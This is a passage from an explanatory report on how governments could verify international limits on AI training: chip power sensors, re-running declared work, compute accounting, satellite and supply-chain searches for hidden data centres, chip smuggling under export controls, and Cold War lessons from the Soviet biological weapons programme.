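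Taps between the chips inside a data centre would give better evidence of training, since the chips exchange enormous amounts of data at every step. According to Baker and colleagues, tapping all this traffic would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing whether simple optical splitters can work at the speed of these links.

Inspectors could also limit the network instead of recording it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to everything else. Such a group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large distributed training run. Inspectors would need to check cables and switches, but not code. This suits a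 data centre that a state says it uses only to serve customers, but it would be useless at a site where the agreement allows large training runs.

### Power meters and other sensors

A chip's pattern of electricity use depends on what it is computing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a trained model ("inference") and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on previously unseen models. When they disguised training as inference, one of the disguises reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but an additional rule raised it to at least 98%.

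That method relies on examples of what inspectors are looking for. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work on a single H200 GPU and had software flag anything that looked different. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

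If 10,000 chips each had a sensor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and react only when many sensors went off together, as would probably happen during a large training run. Nobody can say yet how well this would work, because Kimpson tested one chip running one small model. A real data centre serves many models, and the inspectorate would need a reference recording of every permitted type of work.

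The reference recording needs the most protection. If it leaves out a permitted task, the monitor may raise constant false alarms, which inspectors will at least notice. Other faults in the recording can make the monitor miss hidden training. Inspectors therefore have to control the recording, repeat it on several days, and regularly test the monitor with known training that resembles permitted work as closely as possible. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have been harmless.

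One power meter for a whole building is much easier to install than thousands of sensors. Training gives the building's power use a recognisable rhythm, because the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that software following this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

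The most effective disguise tested escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of observation still exposed 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% more computation to reach the same result, which would make the run easier to detect by other means. However, all the power readings came from a simulation. In a real data centre, cooling, batteries and other customers could also affect the readings, and some ordinary work draws power in a rhythm similar to that of training.

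### Re-running pieces of declared work

Sensors may show that a data centre did some training, but not that it was the training the state declared. To check the declaration, inspectors pick a random piece of the declared run. The developer supplies the data, the settings and the weights from the start of that piece, and computers that both sides trust repeat the calculation. If the declaration is true, they should arrive at the weights the developer saved at the end of the piece.

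Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose a developer declares a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and divides it into 10,000 equal pieces. If 1% of the pieces were false, re-running 300 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. The re-runs would take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a week on 1,000 H100s at 40% of their maximum speed. A government could afford this, but there are no 1,000 chips today that two rivals both trust.

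Under Cankaya's proposal for the sealed room, the parties would not have to trust one another's computers. The operator, the inspectorate and a third party would each bring their own, built from different components, and all the computers would receive the same inputs. No result would leave the room unless their outputs matched. For heavy calculations, a small trusted device could send work to an ordinary AI chip without revealing the answer the developer had declared, so even a compromised chip could not simply return that answer.

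The results will not always match exactly, even if everyone is honest. Computers round numbers, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals, and these differences grow over a long calculation. Inspectors who insist on exact matches will therefore accuse honest developers, but accepting approximate matches gives dishonest ones some room to cheat. Cankaya has shown that software can reproduce the rounding exactly for inference with a four-billion-parameter model if the operator records details such as the type of chip and how many requests it processed together. Nobody has made this efficient for the largest models.

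Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. It would remove the need for a sealed room, but it is still very slow. Researchers took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100, an older chip, to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) correctly. The processing itself should take that chip about half a second.

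A match confirms that the declared work is genuine. Without this check, a state could invent work to account for its chips' computing time. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would need further tests to recognise declarations designed to pass partial re-running. A match also does not show whether the state left work out of the declaration.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is meant to expose what a declaration leaves out. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that, once inspectors have confirmed the declared work, too little chip time remains for a violation. If N is the number of H100-equivalents, u the share of their maximum speed that they achieve (utilisation), t the time in seconds and D the declared work, then

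unexplained computation = N × 10^15 × u × t − D.

Take 10,000 H100-equivalents running for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. They yield about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. If the declared runs add up to 8 × 10^24, about 2.4 × 10^24 is unexplained. Under an agreement that limited training runs to 10^24 FLOP, that would be enough for two forbidden runs. But the result depends heavily on the figure for utilisation:

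| Assumed utilisation | Total computation (FLOP) | Unexplained (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 8.0 × 10^24 | almost none |
| 35% | 9.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 1.17 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

An error of five percentage points in utilisation amounts to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a whole run at the limit. If an inspectorate assumed 40% utilisation and an honest operator's chips achieved only 31%, the inspectorate would wrongly suspect the operator of two violations.

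Re-running pieces of the declared work can narrow the range. If they run at 40% utilisation on the same type of chip, all the work should have taken about 23 days, and the operator has to account for the other seven days of the month. There are many innocent explanations, such as repairs, failed experiments and scientific work unrelated to AI. If the operator says the chips were idle for a week, a power meter can confirm it, but a meter is far less useful if the operator says they ran inefficient work all month.

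Energy use, however, is only a rough guide to the amount of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much energy an A100 used per operation. In a number format common in AI training, this ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers it was multiplying. At those rates, the declared 8 × 10^24 operations could have used anything from 2.4 to 4.9 gigawatt-hours. A meter reading anywhere in that range would be consistent with the declaration, even if some of the energy had gone to a large amount of undeclared work.

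Kimpson and colleagues express the resulting uncertainty as a share of the machine's maximum capacity. In the worst case, even a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed one because capacity is measured for the declared number format, and chips run faster in simpler formats. It is an upper bound, but a schedule they constructed did hide work equal to 0.41 times capacity. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included re-running the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059.

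In the example, the maximum capacity over 30 days is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If H100s behaved like the A100s in the study, about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work could go undetected even in the best case, so power measurements and re-running together would not be enough to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP at this data centre.

They would be more than enough for a limit of 10^26 FLOP. At 2.4 × 10^24 unexplained FLOP a month, a developer would need about three and a half years to complete a hidden run of that size. But across a country with a million H100-equivalents, the same error of five percentage points in utilisation amounts to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a month, which exceeds the limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could spread a single run over many smaller data centres, so an inspectorate has to add up the unexplained computation for the whole country. The more chips a state owns, the harder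 it therefore is for inspectors to enforce a low cap.

If governments lower the cap to keep up with better training methods while the stock of chips keeps growing, compute accounting will become less useful each year. Baker and colleagues therefore expect checks from outside the chip to be most useful in the early years of an agreement. Certificates from inside the chip could be more precise, but they require hardware that rival governments could trust.

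### How close are these checks to being ready?

Harack and colleagues at Oxford concluded in 2025 that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. In the same year, Baker and colleagues wrote that states could probably circumvent the hardware layers until research had made substantial progress. These conclusions are compatible. A network tap requires no new science, but engineers still have to build one, let experts attack it, fix the faults and install it at every large data centre. Baker and colleagues also found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, so they are more pessimistic about the current equipment than about its prospects.

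At least one estimate of development time has been optimistic. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one type of secure device for attaching to existing chips in less than two years. They expected most other mechanisms to need years of research. Cankaya's 2026 draft still lists basic questions about network taps, including how to install them securely and how to power them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that demonstrating their gateway would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so money is probably not the main obstacle to a prototype.

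The evidence published by late 2026 comes mostly from small experiments. The power sensors have worked on single chips, and the method for monitoring a whole building has worked in simulation. Exact re-running has worked for one fairly small model. Amodo Design has run a first test of memory wiping, in which inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data to confirm that it holds nothing else. The gateway for fingerprinting traffic exists as a detailed specification. Britain's confidential testing with Anthropic came closest to real use, but the company was cooperating with a friendly government.

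Scher and Thiergart suggest that if two governments wanted an agreement before this equipment was ready, greater access for inspectors could often take its place. Inspectors who live near a data centre could watch the cables, guard the meters and be present when the operator starts a large run. They would also learn more about the site than a well-designed tap would reveal, so the governments most worried about espionage have the strongest reason to pay for the equipment.

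## Finding data centres that were never declared

Inspectors can use network taps, power meters and re-runs to check only the data centres they know about. A state that wanted to break a limit on training runs might prefer to use one it had never declared. Outsiders can search for such a site with satellite images and electricity records, or they can count the chips that factories have made and try to trace each one. The search can miss a well-hidden site, and the count may show that, for example, 50,000 chips are missing without showing where they are.

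### What satellites show

A large data centre needs a lot of equipment outside its walls. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the usual signs: a very large building with a flat, pale roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators that look like shipping containers, and cooling equipment. Cooling towers are the easiest to recognise, because they stand in blocks with large round fans on top.

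Images are particularly good for checking claims about construction. Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its new 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork was still nearing completion in August. Images from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, show fenced construction yards on the site.

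Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, showed 35 gas turbines in spring 2025, although the available permits covered only 15. Residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Researchers who counted the cooling units at Colossus estimated its power use at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published figure of 300. Images can therefore show a site's rough size, but not the number or type of chips inside.

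In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because a large flat building may be a warehouse and some data centres have no visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, often finds a precise address in permits and other documents before it studies the images, according to its *Methodology*. A government that is hiding a military data centre is unlikely to publish its building permit. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites by August 2026, but the group has warned that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be too obscure to appear in any news report or database, according to 404 Media.

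### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that outsiders can find most data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection becomes much harder, mainly because the cooling equipment changes:

| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Cooling visible from above | Others with similar power use |
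|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335–1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1,325–30,000 data centres, plus supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 data centres, plus millions of commercial customers in the US alone |

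A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building therefore stands out. A smaller cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a 2025 test of image-recognition software by Joshua Clymer. The software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small sample, and software that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single open study, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies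 may have better methods.

False alarms would also add up across a whole country. If software checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 buildings.

Electricity records can narrow the list of possible sites, because a busy data centre draws a nearly constant load, while an office uses much less power at night. So few customers draw a steady 10 megawatts that a government could ask for an explanation of each one, but far too many draw 0.1 megawatts for this to work. Electricity companies in the host state hold the records, and the state may refuse to release them or tell the companies to change them. A state can also generate power for a hidden site off the grid. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. If the grid's records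 show no large customer, that is therefore only weak evidence that no hidden site exists. An unexplained power supply, like the one at Tarmiya in Iraq, is much stronger evidence that something is wrong.

### When a government hides the building

All these estimates are for sites that nobody has tried to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if a government tries to hide sites, nobody can rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They describe the effect of deliberate concealment as very uncertain, and there is little public evidence to reduce that uncertainty.

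An extreme case is a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents there. Satellites would probably not detect the site's heat once it was running, and underwater microphones would pick up a hum much like that of a wind farm or a passing ship.

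Construction would be much harder to hide. Only a limited number of shipyards can build the pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cables. Analysts can track those ships and watch the yards by satellite.

Maintenance would provide further opportunities for detection. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would have a fault about every half hour. Many repairs require somebody to unplug and clean a part by hand, so a state would need either frequent visits by ship or a lot of spare equipment. Teague and colleagues conclude that a data centre would be much easier to hide underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

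For those sites, too, evidence from the construction period may be the most useful. Satellite companies keep old images, so analysts who become suspicious of a finished building can look back at its excavation and foundations. The foundations sometimes show how many rows of equipment the builders planned. Old images also help analysts assess sites that a state finished before it signed an agreement.

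Baker and colleagues suggest examining the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. They expect that a well-hidden site with strict internal secrecy would be hard to find by this and most other methods. The chips may be easier to trace because few companies can make them.

### Counting the chips

A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all the advanced processors and dominates the process that packages them together with memory. Three companies make the high-speed memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that a secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today. If that worked, a hidden stock could not grow after an agreement began, and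 outsiders would only need to find chips that had gone missing earlier. In principle the sum is simple:

missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips located.

By the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million. That is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If those million chips each matched an H100 and all worked together at 40% utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

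Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. The same research had matched only 15% of the chips to particular data centres, partly because it concentrated on large sites. The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts chips rented by OpenAI and Anthropic under the cloud companies that own them.

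These methods can produce large errors without any deception. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group corrected an error in how it treated Oracle's chips, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. That equals the computing power of about 100 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. To be sure that a stock of 20.2 million was not missing even one such site, inspectors would need a count accurate to about 0.05%.

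The stock has grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page updated in November 2026, the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Ownership remains concentrated, which makes the count easier. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

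Since 2022, about 72% of that computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for Chinese computing systems as lower bounds because so little information is public. Chinese production also weakens the supply chain argument, because TSMC's records don't cover chips made in Chinese factories. An inspectorate would have to count those chips as they leave the factory or rely on the government's reported total.

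### Export controls as a live test

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so it has spent four years trying to learn where chips go. The results are discouraging, although the test is one-sided because China never agreed to the restrictions and does not prohibit the sale of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total computing power.

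The estimate combines two approaches. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists have reported as smuggled, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips. If 200,000 of the reported chips really reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%. The second approach multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each probably sells.

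Earlier estimates are broadly similar. CNAS (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, based partly on 132 online listings for restricted chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk later put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

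Comparing deliveries with a physical count can reveal that processors are unaccounted for, but not where they are. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the roughly 50,000 unaccounted-for processors reached China.

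Inspectors who count equipment in person can also be deceived. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues for allegedly diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they are accused of faking documents and using dummy equipment to pass audits. Nuclear inspectors have long worried about the similar use of dummy fuel. The indictment specifically traces servers worth $510 million to China, and most of the allegations in such cases have yet to be proved in court.

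Customs records offer another comparison, since two governments record the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries may record goods in transit differently, so the gap does not prove smuggling. But a smuggler who falsifies the papers in one country has to make the papers in the other match to avoid leaving a discrepancy.

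C4ADS (2026), a report by a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. Both figures are tiny compared with 660,000, which illustrates how little of the trade appears in public documents. The report calls for meaningful checks on buyers after a sale.

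The United States already makes such end-use checks on exports of military equipment through the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which confirms that foreign buyers are genuine and use the goods as agreed. Wasil and colleagues suggest the programme as a model for AI hardware, but American officials would need Beijing's permission for each site visit on Chinese territory.

Recent American rules for licensed sales to China therefore leave much of the checking to others. The US export-control agency, BIS, requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries. The Chinese buyer screens its own customers. The laboratory can confirm what an exporter sent, but not where the chips are a year later.

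Chips could also report their own location. In one version, a server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server were in Singapore, this would rule out mainland China. The method works only if nobody extracts the key. If a chip stops replying, it is hard to tell whether it has broken down, lost its connection or been moved to a hidden site.

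### Renting computing power abroad

A state does not need to own chips or keep them on its territory to train AI models on them. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, intending to train AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). Satellite images of China would not have shown this training, and no chips had to cross the Chinese border.

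A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies from China or certain other countries access to computing power above a set threshold, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

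The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, so a company cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing a job between linked sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers chips already in place. Under another provision, described in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This resembles the American presumption about goods from Xinjiang, and it gives data centres a strong reason to find out who their customers are.

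The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. In Malaysia, the trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. An inspectorate could compare the two figures and seek an explanation from a site with 10,000 processors that used almost no electricity.

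The American threshold would be too high for some treaties that researchers have proposed. The strictest proposed limit on a single training run is 10^24 FLOP, which 750 H100s can perform in 39 days at 40% utilisation.

### Which limits could outsiders enforce?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in four proposals from 2025. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10^25. Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre in a separate proposal, would set it at 10^27. The time that a hidden site would need to reach each limit, at 40% utilisation, is roughly:

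| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days | Probably, though not certainly if the state hides it |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Usually, unless the state hides it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years | Probably not |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years | Almost certainly not |

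A state would need a hidden site of about 80,000 H100-equivalents to break a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year, and a site that large would be difficult to conceal. A site of 1,000 could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. Even 100 H100-equivalents inside a shipping container could break the lower limit in less than a year.

A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits much more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose a low one because they want to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft also calls for monitoring any group of chips equivalent to 16 or more H100s. Sixteen H100s would fit in two ordinary servers, so no search from outside could find every such group. The draft depends mainly on owners declaring their existing chips and moving them to monitored sites, and a state that wanted to cheat could leave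 some chips undeclared.

A limit that is enforceable today will become harder to enforce as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. A hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need almost eight years for the first training run, but only 107 days for the second.

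Computing power per watt is also growing, by a factor of about 1.6 a year according to Scher and Thiergart. After three years at that rate, a 10-megawatt site, just small enough to escape notice, would contain about 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The largest site that satellites might miss would therefore become four times as powerful while governments were lowering the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden sites will fail before tracking new chips or monitoring declared sites does.

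### Research that needs only a few chips

An agreement could try to slow this decline by restricting research into better training methods, but much of that research needs very little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studied 36 innovations used in two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Limiting every developer to eight H100s, which fit in one server, would still have allowed about half of them.

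In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers clusters the size of one such server effectively undetectable, and knows of no method that could reliably find all of them in the world. About half of the innovations needed less than around 10^21 FLOP of total computation, which one of these servers could perform in about four days. A clean result from a search for data centres is therefore almost no evidence that a state has kept a promise to stop this kind of research.

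Barnett's finding is based on past work by researchers who were free to use more computing power and could learn from larger experiments elsewhere. A secret group with one server might not have found the same innovations. Barnett also found that, among innovations needing significant resources, the requirement has been doubling each year.

Many ideas that look promising on a few chips don't work in a large model. Scher cites experienced developers who say they need larger experiments to identify the ideas worth pursuing, and research showing that the benefits of several of the most important innovations vary with scale. Larger experiments use more chips and electricity, so outsiders are more likely to detect them. How much developers would be held back without these experiments is still disputed, and may change as AI systems take over more of the research.

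## Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Satellites cannot detect a group doing forbidden AI research on one server, but the group's members know what they are doing. Much of what outsiders know about state-run concealment came from insiders. Vitaly Stepanov, an anti-doping official, and his wife Yuliya, a runner, helped expose Russia's doping scheme, as Grigory Rodchenkov did later. Insiders can tell inspectors which building to visit and what a machine is for, which instruments often cannot establish. But inspectors cannot count on a defector coming forward in time, and sources may be mistaken, dishonest or too frightened to talk.

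### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union was one of three depositaries, governments with special responsibility for the treaty. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Soviet leaders decided at about the time they signed the treaty to expand their biological weapons work using the new methods of genetic engineering.

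Much of the Soviet Union's biological weapons work went to Biopreparat, which the government created in 1973. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes it as a "civilian" cover, within the health ministry, for weapons research, development and production. The cover was plausible because a vaccine institute and a weapons institute need much of the same equipment. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of at least 47 laboratories and test sites with more than 40,000 workers, about 9,000 of them scientists.

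### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The first reports to reach the West came from émigrés that October. Declassified files collected in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show how much these reports varied. An émigré newspaper in Frankfurt wrote of thousands of deaths and later of an explosion at a secret military site, while a source for US intelligence put the deaths at 40 to 60. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation, Compound 19.

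The Soviet government said that people had eaten contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence, and he doubted it, partly because most of it was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet physicians came to the United States and presented details of 96 cases, including 64 deaths that they blamed on infected meat. The next year Meselson told the Senate that the evidence supported their explanation.

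Meselson finally got into the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) had to reconstruct the outbreak from other evidence. The researchers had a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, local pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and the names on gravestones. They also interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead to find out where each patient had been in early April 1979.

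When Meselson and colleagues mapped 66 patients at their probable daytime locations, 60 fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long that began at Compound 19. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. Weather records from an archive in Colorado showed that the wind blew along this line for most of 2 April and hardly ever during the rest of the month. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19 on 2 April.

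The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quotes Meselson as calling this "definitive proof". It was strong evidence of where the anthrax came from but did not show what the laboratory was doing with it. Meselson thought the release might have been small enough to come from defensive research, which the convention allows, while American specialists thought it must have been far larger. According to PBS Frontline, Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale and that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

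The émigrés were right about the main point but wrong about the explosion and the number of deaths. Meselson's early doubts about the sources were reasonable, but the alternative explanation rested on medical evidence that the Soviet government chose to show. The 1994 study was more reliable because it combined many people's memories with records that the KGB had missed or could not reach.

### Pasechnik's defection and the managed visits

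By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence had collected considerable evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme, but Kelly, a British weapons inspector, writes that it took a defector to get their leaders' attention. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his information showed that the programme was ten times larger than the two countries had estimated. President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit.

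An American and British team visited four institutes in January 1991. They chose sites that Pasechnik knew well, but negotiating the terms took so long that the Soviet authorities had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors found none of this convincing, largely because they already had an insider's account to compare it with.

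Alibek defected in 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement, the Trilateral Agreement, that let each visit the others' non-military biological sites. When Russia held an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute that November, the foreign observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The investigators still concluded that nothing improper was happening there.

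In 1993 and 1994 the visitors returned to Obolensk and saw three new sites, where they found large production plants in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. But the two sides argued over where one site ended and the next began, and Russia never admitted the visitors to its military laboratories. In return, Russian teams visited American sites, including two that belonged to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. The process ended in 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that nobody answered. Kelly still counts it as an achievement, because the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites.

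How long the programme ran before outsiders had firm proof depends on what counts as proof:

| Date | Evidence available to outsiders | Years since the ban took effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Émigré rumours of an accident | 4.5 |
| October 1989 | Pasechnik's account from inside Biopreparat | 14.5 |
| January 1991 | Visits that supported his account | 16 |
| May 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin's public admission | 17 |
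| November 1994 | The study that traced the anthrax to Compound 19 | 19.5 |

Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme arguably took 15 to 17 years to emerge, and even then it covered only part of the programme. Zilinskas notes that almost everything outsiders know comes from Biopreparat's civilian staff, who lacked the clearance to learn about top-level decisions. The military officers who ran the programme have never spoken about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive, and Russian officials under President Vladimir Putin have gone back to calling it defensive.

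### Sources with an agenda, and governments with one

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. UN inspectors had already pressed Iraq into admitting that it had made biological agents, but it still denied putting them into weapons. Within two weeks after he fled, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and led inspectors to a chicken farm where they found more than half a million pages of documents. Kamel had not yet spoken to the inspectors, but the Iraqi government presumably expected him to tell them everything and wanted to make its own disclosures first.

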